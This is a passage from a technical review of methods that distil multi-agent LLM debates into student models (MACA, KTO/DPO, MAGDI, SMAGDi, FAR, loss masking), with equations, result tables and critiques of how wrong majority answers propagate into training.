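$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = -\lambda_+ \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid q)}{p_0(y^+ \mid q)}\right) - \lambda_- \log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid q)}{p_0(y^- \mid q)}\right)$$

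averaged over the majority texts in the first term and the minority texts in the second. The weights *λ₊* and *λ₋* keep the larger group from dominating. Unlike DPO, KTO can learn from a unanimous debate. After A's surrender, Record 2 would give it three texts ending in 24 to make more probable.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a single copy answering alone, averaged over the three datasets.

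| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Consensus reward | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3B | 36.4 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| Phi-4B | 45.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Llama-8B | 36.8 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 50.1 | 58.2 |

Fine-tuning changed little or did harm, much as it did in CANON when a model copied its own agreed solutions. DPO did best for three of the four models. The exception was Phi-4B, because on MathQA the reward raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 45.5%, while DPO lowered it slightly. Samanta and colleagues argue that preference learning works better because it compares whole chains of reasoning, while the reward depends only on the final answer. But the reward beat DPO in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, so the ranking depends on the set-up.

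The trained copies also debated better. Three copies of Llama-8B reached 59.7% on MATH after DPO, up from 32.8%. For copies that answer alone, training on pairs from the end of the debate worked better than training on pairs from a vote on independent answers, for all four models on both MATH and GSM8K. Llama-8B gained 17.1 points on MATH from the debate pairs and 3.7 from the vote pairs. Choi and colleagues had found that debate does little to improve the accuracy of a vote, so this result suggests that debate can improve training texts without improving labels. Including the other copies' answers in the prompt explains little of the difference, because it had no consistent effect on copies that answered alone.

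The limit of 256 tokens per response makes all these results harder to interpret. A response cut off by the limit gave no answer and could not match the majority, so the models partly learned to finish in time. Samanta and colleagues attribute most of the gains to better reasoning. But when they doubled the limit at test time, a Llama-3B model trained on all three datasets gained 6.4 points on MATH instead of 21.2, and lost 0.2 points on GSM8K instead of gaining 10.8. Qwen-2B kept most of its gain on GSM8K, at 24.6 points compared with 27.8.

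### Wrong majorities in MACA

During training, the probability of the majority responses stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the probability of the minority responses fell much more. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by discouraging minority answers. If so, the training's strongest effect is also to discourage correct answers that lose the vote.

Rejected arguments often had the right answer. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses were right, and so were 28.1% of the minority responses. Two different answers can't both be right, so for more than a quarter of the rejected arguments, training would prefer an argument with a wrong answer.

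One of the printed debates resembles Record 2. A couple has a flight at 8 pm, has to check in two hours early and needs an hour to reach the terminal, so they must leave by 5 pm. The three copies answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. After reading the others' work, the first copy switches to 9 pm. The third points out that the others are adding time to the departure when they should subtract it, and keeps its answer of 5 pm. The vote selects 9 pm, so the third copy's response becomes the negative example even though it correctly explains the mistake.

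Samanta and colleagues say that training corrected cases like this even though the debate data contained them. In another printed example, two of three untrained copies calculated that a car could go 48 miles on a full tank and outvoted the third, which had the right answer, 300. After training, all three answered 300. The formula for *ε* predicts this for scattered mistakes, because correct pairs on similar questions outweigh the reversed ones. But a few chosen examples can't show what happens to a mistake that most copies usually make. The paper has no separate results for questions where the majority was wrong, although it lists amplifying existing biases as a possible risk.

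Comparing the vote with an answer key doesn't settle the question either. Over four models and two datasets, single copies trained with DPO averaged 51.5% with labels from the vote and 49.1% with labels from the key. The vote probably also supplied more pairs, since it can give one even if every copy is wrong, whereas the key needs at least one right copy and one wrong one. The higher average therefore may not mean that wrong labels do no harm. Labels from either source can also teach a model to finish within 256 tokens. Some of the results with the key were erratic, too. With KTO, training on the key's labels reduced Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3% to 27.3%, while training on the vote's raised it to 66.3%.

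*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a similarly surprising result from training models to judge answers to questions about images. Models trained on pairs chosen by a vote among 16 answers did better than models trained on pairs filtered for correctness, by 8.6% and 9.5% on two benchmarks. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when both sets had the same number of pairs. The paper suggests that a judge can pick the right answer for unsound reasons, so filtering for correctness may keep judgments as faulty as D's discount argument.

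### Does the mistake have to be plausible?

Rejected texts can help a student indirectly, by improving the reasoning it learns from. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) compares two models that reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its questions and visible answers. Both learned from the same genuine reasoning, one by fine-tuning and the other by DPO with rejected texts added. Students trained on the DPO model's reconstructions scored 2.4 to 16.7 points higher on five benchmarks.

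It is less clear that rejected texts help because they show plausible mistakes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, changed only the source of the rejected answers and kept the questions and preferred answers the same. Their students had 7 to 72 billion parameters and first learned to imitate correct programs written by GPT-4o. DPO then trained them to prefer other correct programs over programs that had failed at least one test. Failed programs from a smaller model worked better in all 18 combinations of student and source, although a student that learns most from its own likely mistakes should benefit most from its own failed programs. For a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model replaced a model of the student's own size as the source.

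Cai and colleagues found that failed programs worked better as negative examples than gibberish of the same length, even when attached to other questions. Shuffling the code did not remove all of this advantage. The gibberish added little to the students' gains from further training on the correct programs. Some of the benefit of negative examples therefore comes from steering the student away from bad code in general. That wouldn't teach the student to avoid a specific mistake, such as multiplying 12 by 2 when 2 dollars buys three pens.

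Cai and colleagues suggest that near misses give DPO too little contrast. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the key step wrong. A near miss gets that step right but never returns a number below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. Similarly, B's "12 times 2" should offer more contrast with A's argument than a chain that counts four packs but gets the last multiplication wrong.

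This evidence weakens the argument for using plausible mistakes as negative examples but doesn't refute it, because Cai and colleagues measured overall performance, not how often students repeated a particular error. A developer who wants to stop one known mistake may still need examples of that mistake. A developer who only wants higher average accuracy could probably use negatives from a small model, which take less compute to generate than a debate among large ones.

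### Debate and Reflect: the student joins in

In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) looked for the student's own mistakes by putting it in the debate. The student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, debated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. After each round, the system checked every answer against an answer key. Models that were wrong wrote a reflection on their mistake, and models that were right wrote feedback for them. All of this went into the prompt for the next round.

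The student first fine-tuned on correct responses, without any text from earlier rounds. It then trained on "preference trees". The root of each tree is a prompt the models received in one round, including the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback. The branches are a right and a wrong response to that prompt. The loss is DPO with this history added to the question. If B repeated 24 in Record 1 after reading A's criticism, the pair would teach the student to prefer 8 to 24 when the prompt includes that criticism.

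The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH and on three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. RPO is DPO plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred text, which is meant to keep that text from becoming less probable.

| Training | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 18.5 | 49.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 as the only teacher | 30.7 | 30.8 | 62.8 | 16.6 | 35.2 |
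| Correct debate responses | 32.7 | 29.2 | 64.4 | 17.6 | 36.0 |
| Correct responses, then preference pairs | 33.2 | 34.8 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 38.2 |
| Correct responses, then pairs with RPO | 36.6 | 32.0 | 66.9 | 17.0 | 38.1 |

The second stage raised the average score by 2.2 points, mostly through gains in physics. Judging from the scores, the tests had about 325 questions in physics and 205 in computer science, so the student got 18 more answers right in physics and one more in computer science. On MATH, the pairs didn't help Mistral, but they raised the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.1% to 48.0%. RPO made almost no difference to the average, and Zhou, Huang and Liao found no clear link between the probability of the preferred texts and accuracy. The drop in probability that DPO allows may therefore matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests.

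The reflections and feedback mattered most when the student could correct itself. In physics, the student's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.9% when it reflected on its first answer, and to 37.5% when it criticised that answer in the role of a teacher. The researchers then removed parts of the training data and repeated both tests.

| Removed from the training data | Accuracy after reflecting | Accuracy after criticising as a teacher |
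|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| Reflections | 33.8 | 32.6 |
| Teachers' feedback | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Both | 31.4 | 31.1 |

Feedback from the teachers helped more than the reflections, which suggests that explaining a mistake is more useful than only marking the response as rejected. But the preference pairs came with this extra text, so the gain over fine-tuning doesn't measure the effect of the rejected responses alone.

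In this method, the answer key determines which models criticise which, as well as choosing the pairs. In Record 2, the system would have asked A to explain B and C's mistake and asked B and C to reflect on it, and A would probably not have given in. If the system had used a vote instead, B and C would have explained to A why 8 was wrong. The student would then have learned from a reversed pair and a diagnosis of an error that A never made.

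### MAS-OPD: a verdict only the teacher reads

*MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses information about which model was wrong without building preference pairs. Two students take different roles, such as writing code and testing it. They answer separately and revise their work if they disagree. During training, an automatic verifier identifies which one made the mistake, and the teacher, Qwen3-14B, receives this verdict before scoring the students' next replies. The students are told only that they disagree, both during training and afterwards.

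In this form of on-policy distillation, each token's score is

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

and training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less so. (A second term, which keeps the two roles distinct, adds to this score.) Suppose a student in A's position begins its revision with words of surrender that it had a 60% chance of writing. A teacher that knows the student was right might give those words a 5% chance. The score is −2.5, and the student becomes less likely to give in.

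Taking the verdicts away from the teacher lowered the accuracy of 1.7-billion-parameter students from 30.4% to 28.7% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and from 11.5% to 10.6% on the programming problems of CodeContests. Zhong and colleagues also found that, before training, the students' most common failure in disagreements about code was to change an output that was already right, as A did. Training without the verdicts made this much rarer, but the students then kept wrong outputs more often than any other system in the comparison. Training with the verdicts reduced both failures, so the students had learned something about when to change an output. But they still worked as a pair after training and could take a disagreement as a sign that one of them was wrong, which a student answering the pen question alone couldn't do.

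## Training on the graph of a discussion

A preference pair records which of two arguments won but not what each teacher had read. In Record 2, A's final "24" looks much like B's opening "24", although A had already worked out the right answer and B hadn't. A discussion graph preserves this difference by linking each answer to the earlier answers its teacher had read.

### Record 2 as a graph

Chen and colleagues, who built MAGDI on such graphs, number the rounds from 0 (the opening answers) to *R*. With *n* teachers, the graph has nodes *V* and edges *E*:

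$$V = \{v_{i,j} : 1 \le i \le n,\ 0 \le j \le R\}$$

$$E = \{(v_{i,j},\, v_{k,j+1}) : 1 \le i,k \le n,\ 0 \le j < R\}$$

Node *v_{i,j}* is the full text that teacher *i* wrote in round *j*, labeled *y* = 1 if its final answer is right and *y* = 0 if it is wrong. Edges run from every answer in one round to every answer in the next, because each teacher reads all the answers from the previous round.

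In Record 2, only A's opening answer of 8 is marked 1. Three of the nine edges lead to A's revised answer: one from A's own 8 and one from each of the 24s given by B and C. These edges show that A gave up a right answer after reading two wrong ones.

The edges into A's revised answer don't show that B and C persuaded A. The revised answers of B and C have the same three incoming edges, though neither teacher changed its answer. Since every teacher reads everything, the edges depend only on the number of teachers and rounds. Three teachers and at most three rounds allow only four shapes of graph, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 nodes and 0, 9, 18 or 27 edges. Discussions with the same number of rounds differ only in their texts and marks.

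### How MAGDI trains on the graph

Chen and colleagues collected ReConcile discussions among GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2. They built 1,000 training graphs for each of five benchmarks and used an answer key to mark the nodes. The main student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they trained separately for each benchmark with three losses.

One loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, summed over every right answer *v* from any round:

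$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = \sum_{v:\,y_v=1} \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(v)$$

From Record 2, the student would learn to write only A's opening argument.

The margin loss compares right answers with wrong ones. The student's internal representations of an answer's tokens are averaged with weights into one vector, *h_v*, which an added layer turns into a score *s_v* between −1 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{v:\,y_v=1}\ \sum_{u:\,y_u=0} \max(0,\ 1 - s_v + s_u)$$

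Suppose A's opening argument scores 0.3 and A's later concession scores 0.1. The pair adds 0.8 to the loss, and would add nothing if the opening argument scored at least 1 higher than the concession. This loss trains the student to tell the two texts apart, in the hope that this also improves what the student writes, whereas DPO acts directly on the probability of writing each text.

The third loss uses the edges. A small graph convolutional network starts from *h_v* and updates it twice, each time averaging over linked answers:

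$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here *N(v)* contains answer *v* and the answers linked to it, *W* is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From the result, the network estimates the probability *p̂_v* of each possible mark. The loss is small when the network gives the correct marks a high probability:

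$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}} = -\sum_{v} \log \hat p_v(y_v)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}$$

Chen and colleagues set the weights separately for each benchmark. After training, they discard the graph network, and the student answers from the question alone. The graph can therefore affect an answer only through the changes training made to the student's parameters.

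### Adding one part of the graph at a time

Chen and colleagues trained students on successively larger parts of the same discussions to find out what each part contributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.57 | 57.89 | 60.32 | 44.05 | 7.02 | 46.17 |
| GPT-4's right answers | 69.96 | 66.87 | 68.91 | 47.38 | 8.24 | 52.27 |
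| Three teachers' right answers before discussion | 71.18 | 67.36 | 72.06 | 48.52 | 9.72 | 53.77 |
| All right answers, before and after discussion | 71.62 | 69.31 | 72.34 | 50.11 | 10.66 | 54.81 |
| Right and wrong answers | 72.10 | 70.65 | 71.92 | 50.69 | 11.98 | 55.47 |
| Right and wrong answers with the graph | 74.24 | 72.56 | 72.61 | 52.27 | 12.76 | 56.88 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained student came from GPT-4's answers alone. Each later step raised the average by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The graph raised the score on all five benchmarks, by 1.4 points on average. The gain on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions each require several facts, was 2.1 points, which is only five more right answers out of 229.

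Adding wrong answers lowered the ARC score from 72.34% to 71.92%, a difference of about five of the 1,100 test questions, which may be noise. The teachers also made few mistakes on ARC, so there were few wrong answers for the margin loss to use. The training graphs contained about 500 wrong answers for ARC and almost 3,000 for CommonsenseQA.

Most of these steps also increase the amount of training text. The GPT-4 student was trained on at most one answer per question, and the student of three teachers on up to three. On MATH, the full discussions contained about eight answers per question. Chen and colleagues didn't train a student on the same number of extra answers written without discussion. The 1.0-point gain from post-discussion answers could therefore come from the discussion or from the additional text.

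They also adapted *Distilling Step-by-Step*, Hsieh and colleagues' method of training a student to produce labels and rationales as separate tasks. Using the same discussions from all three teachers, this version averaged 54.76%, almost the same as fine-tuning on all the right answers. On GSM8K, it reached 51.84%, better than every student in the table except the one trained with the graph.

Learning from several teachers may make a student's answers more varied. When Chen and colleagues took a vote among ten responses to each GSM8K question, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 67.4% for the MAGDI student, from 47.4% to 58.6% for the GPT-4 student and from 44.1% to 48.4% for the untrained one. They didn't report this test for the students in between, so the variety could come from the mix of teachers rather than the graph.

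### What the edges contribute

Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of connecting the answers. The averages below cover the same five benchmarks.

| How the answers are connected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No third loss | 55.47 |
| Attention between all tokens in the discussion | 52.79 |
| Attention between whole answers | 54.38 |
| Graph network, every answer linked to every other | 54.70 |
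| Graph network, edges without direction | 56.77 |
| Graph network, directed edges | 56.88 |

An attention mechanism learns from the data which parts of its input to combine. Both versions with attention did worse than the version without the third loss, perhaps because 1,000 discussions are too few to learn the connections from scratch.

Removing the direction of the edges lowered the score by only about a tenth of a point. Without direction, the graph of Record 2 still links A's final 24 to B's opening 24, but it no longer shows which teacher read the other, so a reader can't tell from the order of events that A surrendered.

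When every answer is linked to every other, they all have the same neighbours and so the same average in the formula. The network then has to give A's 8 and B's 24 the same verdict, which makes the marking task impossible. Chen and colleagues take the poor result from this version as evidence that the true edges matter, but the impossible task seems a simpler explanation, so the result is little evidence of the edges' value.

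Even with the real edges, the network mixes the answers' representations. If each answer draws on those its teacher had read, and we ignore the learned weights and ReLU, then after two updates a revised answer in Record 2 keeps one sixteenth of its own representation and takes in five sixteenths of each opening answer's. The network's assessment of the revised answer then depends mostly on the opening answers, so the student may learn more about which questions are hard than about which arguments are sound.

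The paper doesn't compare against a network with no edges, which would mark each answer from its own text. Without that comparison, the 1.4-point gain could come from the extra practice in telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of it probably does, because 2,533 of the 5,000 training graphs have no edges, as all three teachers gave the same answer at the start of those discussions.

Another experiment removed long discussions from the CommonsenseQA training data. Removing the 209 three-round discussions lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 70.7%, and removing the 105 two-round discussions as well lowered it to 69.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that denser graphs are especially valuable. But removing both groups also cut almost a third of the questions, including many of the hardest, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the extra edges in denser graphs help.

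### SMAGDi: weighted edges and two students

Aluru, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *SMAGDi*, tried to put more information into the edges. Their teachers were five copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the roles of lawyer, scientist, mathematician, ethicist and historian. "Continuity" edges connect one teacher's answers from round to round, and "influence" edges connect different teachers. Each influence edge has a weight that depends on the accuracy of a teacher on training examples:

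$$\tilde w_i = \frac{\max(0.1,\ \text{accuracy}_i)}{\sum_j \max(0.1,\ \text{accuracy}_j)}$$

A teacher that was right 80% of the time has twice the weight of one that was right 40% of the time. But the weight doesn't depend on whether another teacher changed its answer, so it measures past accuracy rather than influence in a particular discussion. In Record 2, for example, the weights would be the same if A had kept its answer of 8.

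The student is a pair of 3-billion-parameter models. A decomposer breaks the question into smaller questions and a solver answers them. For the pens, the decomposer might first ask how many packs contain 12 pens and then what that many packs cost. Aluru and colleagues use MAGDI's three losses and add a fourth, which keeps the internal representations of the two models close together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i^{\text{dec}} - z_i^{\text{sol}} \rVert^2$$

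where the two *z* vectors represent example *i* in the decomposer and the solver, and *N* is the number of examples in the batch.

The pair scored 74.6% on StrategyQA and 66.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A single 3-billion-parameter model trained with MAGDI scored 68.3% and 64.0%, and the five teachers scored 84.2% and 76.4%. These results come from a single run. The pair also has twice as many parameters as the MAGDI student and generates several responses per question. Aluru and colleagues didn't test the pair without the graph, so its advantage over MAGDI could come entirely from splitting up the questions. They caution that the comparison may not show MAGDI at its best, because the original version of MAGDI used a different debate system.

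### Re-running MAGDI

Zhou, Huang and Liao ran MAGDI's official code on the debates they had collected for *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*. This raised Mistral's average accuracy to 27.2%, while fine-tuning on the correct responses from the same debates raised it to 36.0%. They suggest that training on three losses at once may not work well with debate data. The loss weights may also have been unsuitable, since Chen and colleagues chose different weights for each of their own benchmarks.

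*Overtaught, Underlearned*, published in October 2026, is a closer test because Zhou, Wang and colleagues used the graphs that Chen and colleagues had released. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-4B-Chat on four of the five benchmarks, leaving out MATH. They also introduced their own method, FAR (fold, attempt and revisit). The table gives accuracy in per cent, by benchmark for Mistral and as an average for Qwen.

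| Training | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | GSM8K | Mistral average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.57 | 55.79 | 42.83 | 43.52 | 50.93 | 50.31 |
| SMAGDi, adapted | 66.81 | 56.15 | 60.92 | 41.32 | 56.30 | 54.12 |
| Fine-tuning on all right answers | 69.00 | 71.83 | 77.30 | 56.56 | 68.67 | 63.03 |
| MAGDI | 72.93 | 71.74 | 77.47 | 56.86 | 69.75 | 63.69 |
| FAR, fold only | 70.31 | 72.97 | 77.65 | 56.71 | 69.41 | 64.10 |
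| FAR, all stages | 77.73 | 76.62 | 82.17 | 60.65 | 74.29 | 66.61 |

In the re-run, MAGDI beat plain fine-tuning on the four benchmarks by an average of only 1.1 points with Mistral and 0.7 with Qwen. Chen and colleagues had found a lead of 2.1 points with Mistral on the same benchmarks. Almost all of the re-run's lead with Mistral came from StrategyQA, where MAGDI got about nine more questions right, and its lead on the other three benchmarks averaged 0.1 points. The lead with Qwen was spread more evenly, with 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and about half a point or less on each of the others.

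These leads also include any benefit from learning to recognise wrong answers, so the graph itself probably accounts for only part of them. Training Mistral on the four benchmarks took 9.8 GPU-hours with MAGDI, including input preparation, compared with 4.3 for plain fine-tuning.

MAGDI's lead over plain fine-tuning disappeared on new kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues trained one student on all four benchmarks together and tested it on physical common sense, arithmetic and medicine. With Mistral, MAGDI averaged 63.5% and plain fine-tuning 64.0%. With Qwen, the averages were 59.0% and 59.3%. Chen and colleagues had reported that MAGDI transferred well to SVAMP, the same arithmetic test, scoring 64.3% compared with 57.5% for a student that had learned only from GPT-4. In the re-run, plain fine-tuning also used all three teachers, and MAGDI was a point behind it on SVAMP with both students.

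In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SMAGDi did much worse than in its own paper. Its average was 12.4 points below plain fine-tuning for Mistral and 8.9 below for Qwen, and on GSM8K both students scored lower than before training. The Mistral student trained with SMAGDi generated 1,065 tokens per correct answer, compared with 137 after plain fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the method to discussions without personas, and they used the student's own starting model to write the smaller questions and their solutions. SMAGDi therefore doesn't transfer easily to these graphs, but this result doesn't refute the original scores.

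The case for training on the edges is weak. The graph may add about a point of accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but no experiment has separated the effect of the edges from the effect of marking answers right or wrong.

### FAR: using the graph to choose what to teach

FAR uses the graph to organise the right answers before training. The student then learns from the chosen texts by ordinary fine-tuning, without a graph network or a loss that uses the edges.

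The fold stage removes repetition. It groups right answers to the same question by history (initial, sustained, corrected or recovered) and by how many of the other teachers were right in the round before. Within each group, it compares the answers by the words they contain, using the student's own representation of each word and giving common words less weight. The number of texts to keep is the effective rank of the group, rounded to a whole number:

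$$k = \text{round}\left(\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)\right)$$

where the *pᵢ* are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the answers, divided by the number of answers. For two answers with similarity *c*, they are (1 + *c*)/2 and (1 − *c*)/2. A similarity of 0.9 gives an effective rank of 1.22, so FAR keeps one answer. A similarity of 0.6 gives 1.65, so it keeps both.

Record 1 has seven right answers in three groups. A's and C's opening answers form one group, their four answers from the later rounds form another, and B's correction is the third. If the answers within each group are similar enough, FAR keeps one answer from each group. It then trains on each kept answer with a learning rate proportional to the size of its group, which is two, four or one.

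The over-teaching rate is Zhou and colleagues' term for the share of right answers that FAR leaves out. In this example it is 4/7, or 57%. In the released graphs, it averaged 39% for Mistral and 40% for Qwen, and was highest on GSM8K, at about half. Training on the remaining texts scored higher than training on all the right answers, by 0.7 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Qwen. Extra answers to the same question therefore seem to add little, which makes it less likely that quantity alone explains the gains Chen and colleagues found.

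Zhou and colleagues didn't test folding without the histories, so their result doesn't show that the histories help. They found that right answers with different histories were, if anything, slightly more similar in wording than those with the same history. A corrected answer evidently reads much like one that was right from the start, at least by this measure of vocabulary.

In the attempt stage, the student answers every training question that at least one teacher got right, which gives its under-learning rate. For Mistral, the rate was 14.9% after plain fine-tuning, 14.4% after MAGDI and 14.8% after folding. For Qwen, it was 21.5%, 20.4% and 21.3%, respectively.

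In the revisit stage, a frozen copy of the student reads a teacher's right answer to each missed question, along with the student's wrong answer, and writes a new explanation. It also rewrites some answers to questions the student got right, choosing those least like the texts that folding kept. FAR accepts an explanation if its final answer matches the key and it passes checks on format, length and arithmetic. The student then trains once on the accepted explanations. There were only 125 to 309 per benchmark, but they raised the average by 4.9 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Qwen.

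Zhou and colleagues tested which part of this stage mattered, using Mistral.

| Further training after folding | Average accuracy | Under-learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.41 | 14.84 |
| Teachers' original answers | 69.87 | 16.26 |
| Student's explanations, solved questions only | 71.42 | 14.89 |
| Student's explanations, missed questions only | 72.53 | 14.68 |
| Student's explanations, both | 74.29 | 14.29 |

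Replaying the teachers' own answers added only 0.5 points, so most of the gain came from having the student rewrite them. The graph's edges play a small part at most, because FAR takes the first usable right answer in the discussion as its source for a missed question, and it could do the same with a plain list of solutions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test explanations of randomly chosen questions, so it is unclear how much the choice of questions mattered.

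Mistral's test accuracy rose by 4.9 points while its under-learning rate fell by only 0.6, so the improvement doesn't come mainly from learning the missed questions. The explanations may have taught it to answer more directly. On StrategyQA, the number of tokens per correct answer fell from 118 to 86 for Mistral and from 147 to 50 for Qwen. In one example, Qwen was asked whether it would be unusual to find a yellow perch in the Red Sea. After folding, it correctly wrote that the perch is a freshwater fish and the sea is salt water, but concluded that finding one there would not be unusual. After the revisit stage, it correctly concluded from the same two facts that it would be.

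The checks on the explanations don't cover every step of the reasoning, so D's discount argument would probably pass.

### Wrong consensus in the graphs

The released graphs contain many cases of wrong consensus. Zhou and colleagues used 4,000 questions, and no teacher was right in any round on 222 of them, including 69 from StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions have yes/no answers, so if the teachers had disagreed, at least one would have been right. All three must therefore have given the same wrong answer to those 69 questions from the start. Those 69 are 9.6% of the 719 StrategyQA questions on which the teachers agreed immediately. Judging from the average number of right answers per graph, immediate agreement was wrong about 14% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 1% of the time on ARC and GSM8K.

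An answer key keeps these mistakes out of what the student learns to write. In MAGDI, the 69 questions have no right answers, and therefore no pairs, so they add nothing to the fine-tuning loss or the margin loss. They only train the graph network to mark their answers wrong. FAR leaves these questions out. Neither experiment can therefore show whether a graph would protect a student if the developer had no answer key.

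If a vote replaced the answer key, the graph would probably offer little protection. All the answers to the 69 questions would be marked 1, and the student would learn to write them. In Record 2, the student would learn five arguments for 24, with A's opening argument as the only negative example. FAR would even classify A's giving in as a correction, because A would appear to have switched from a wrong answer to a right one after reading two correct teachers.

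The shape of a graph gives some warning that a question is hard. In the four sets of graphs, 86% to 99% of the answers were right when the teachers agreed immediately, compared with 50% to 77% when they had to discuss. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since at least one opening answer must be wrong when the teachers disagree. A developer without an answer key could still use the length of a discussion to decide which answers to trust less. But if all the teachers make the same mistake from the start, the graph has three nodes and no edges, just as it does when they all get an easy question right.

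Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how often their students repeated the teachers' wrong answers on new questions. Such a test would have to examine changes like the one in a printed GSM8K example, where someone buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The correct profit is 70,000 dollars, assuming the increase applies to the purchase price. Before training, Mistral answered with a loss of 38,000. After folding, and again after the revisit stage, it answered 40,000, having treated a 150% increase as multiplication by 1.5 and left out the cost of the repairs. The student may have inherited the mistake if GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 also agreed on 40,000, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the teachers' answers to the test questions.

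## Training on whole transcripts and on corrections taken from them

MAGDI and FAR both split a discussion into separate answers before training. A developer can instead train the student on the whole transcript, which keeps B's mistake, A's criticism and B's correction in order. The student might then learn to check and correct answers as well as produce them. It might also learn to make B's mistake, or to give in as A does in Record 2.

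### What the loss rewards in a transcript

The ordinary fine-tuning loss weights every token in a transcript equally. If each message in the pen debates takes 30 tokens, Record 1 has 270 tokens, including 60 in B's two messages for 24. Record 2 has 180 tokens, including 150 in messages that argue for 24 or accept it. Checking only the final answer against an answer key removes Record 2 but keeps all of Record 1, including the 60 tokens in B's "12 times 2" messages.

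A student trained on such text answers a question by writing out a debate with itself. Its accuracy then depends on the chance *e* that its first answer is wrong, the chance *r* that it repairs a wrong first answer, and the chance *g* that it gives up a right one:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-e)(1-g) + e\,r$$

Suppose a student gets 30% of its first answers wrong and never revises, so it scores 70%. Training on transcripts teaches it to correct half of its wrong answers, but also raises its first-answer error rate to 40% and teaches it to abandon one right answer in ten. It now scores 74%. If the developer could teach the corrections without raising that error rate, the score would be 78%, and if the student also never abandoned a right answer, 85%.

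Long transcripts may also be hard to learn from, since Chen and colleagues got worse results from MAGDI when they joined the whole discussion into one sequence of tokens.

### Masking the wrong passages

The developer can leave the mistakes in the transcript but take them out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this for training texts that contain a first answer, a critique and a revision. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes

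$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

where *m_t* is 0 for tokens in a wrong first answer and 1 for all other tokens. In Record 1, the mask would cover B's "12 times 2". Training would no longer make those words more probable, but they would still come before A's criticism and B's correction, so the student would learn what to write after such a mistake.

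A transcript with the mistake masked trains the student on the same correct steps as a clean solution, but the student reads the wrong calculation before them instead of the question alone. It therefore learns to count packs after reading the question and a wrong calculation, which is the position it will be in when it makes a mistake of its own.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's own failed attempts. Each training text joins a wrong start to a new continuation that reaches the right answer, and only the continuation counts towards the loss. A student probably benefits more from practice on its own mistakes than on a teacher's, because it will make its own again. *Agentic-R1* (2025) distils teachers' solutions and excludes from the loss any passage before a switch from incorrect to correct reasoning, as well as any code that failed to run.

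In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), when the model writes a command to go back to an earlier step, the software deletes the failed steps and inserts a short summary of what went wrong. The model reads this summary but is never trained to write it. In the pens example, a line such as "24 rejected, because 2 dollars buys three pens" could replace both of B's wrong messages. To give the student practice with these summaries, the training data includes artificial ones, each followed by a correct continuation.

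Every mask needs a selector to decide which passages are wrong. If a vote sets the mask for Record 2, *m_t* is 0 for A's correct argument and 1 for the other five messages. The student would then learn to write "12 times 2", and A's switch to the wrong answer would count as a correction. Masking therefore protects the student from mistakes that the teachers correct, but not from a wrong consensus.

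### How much the mask matters

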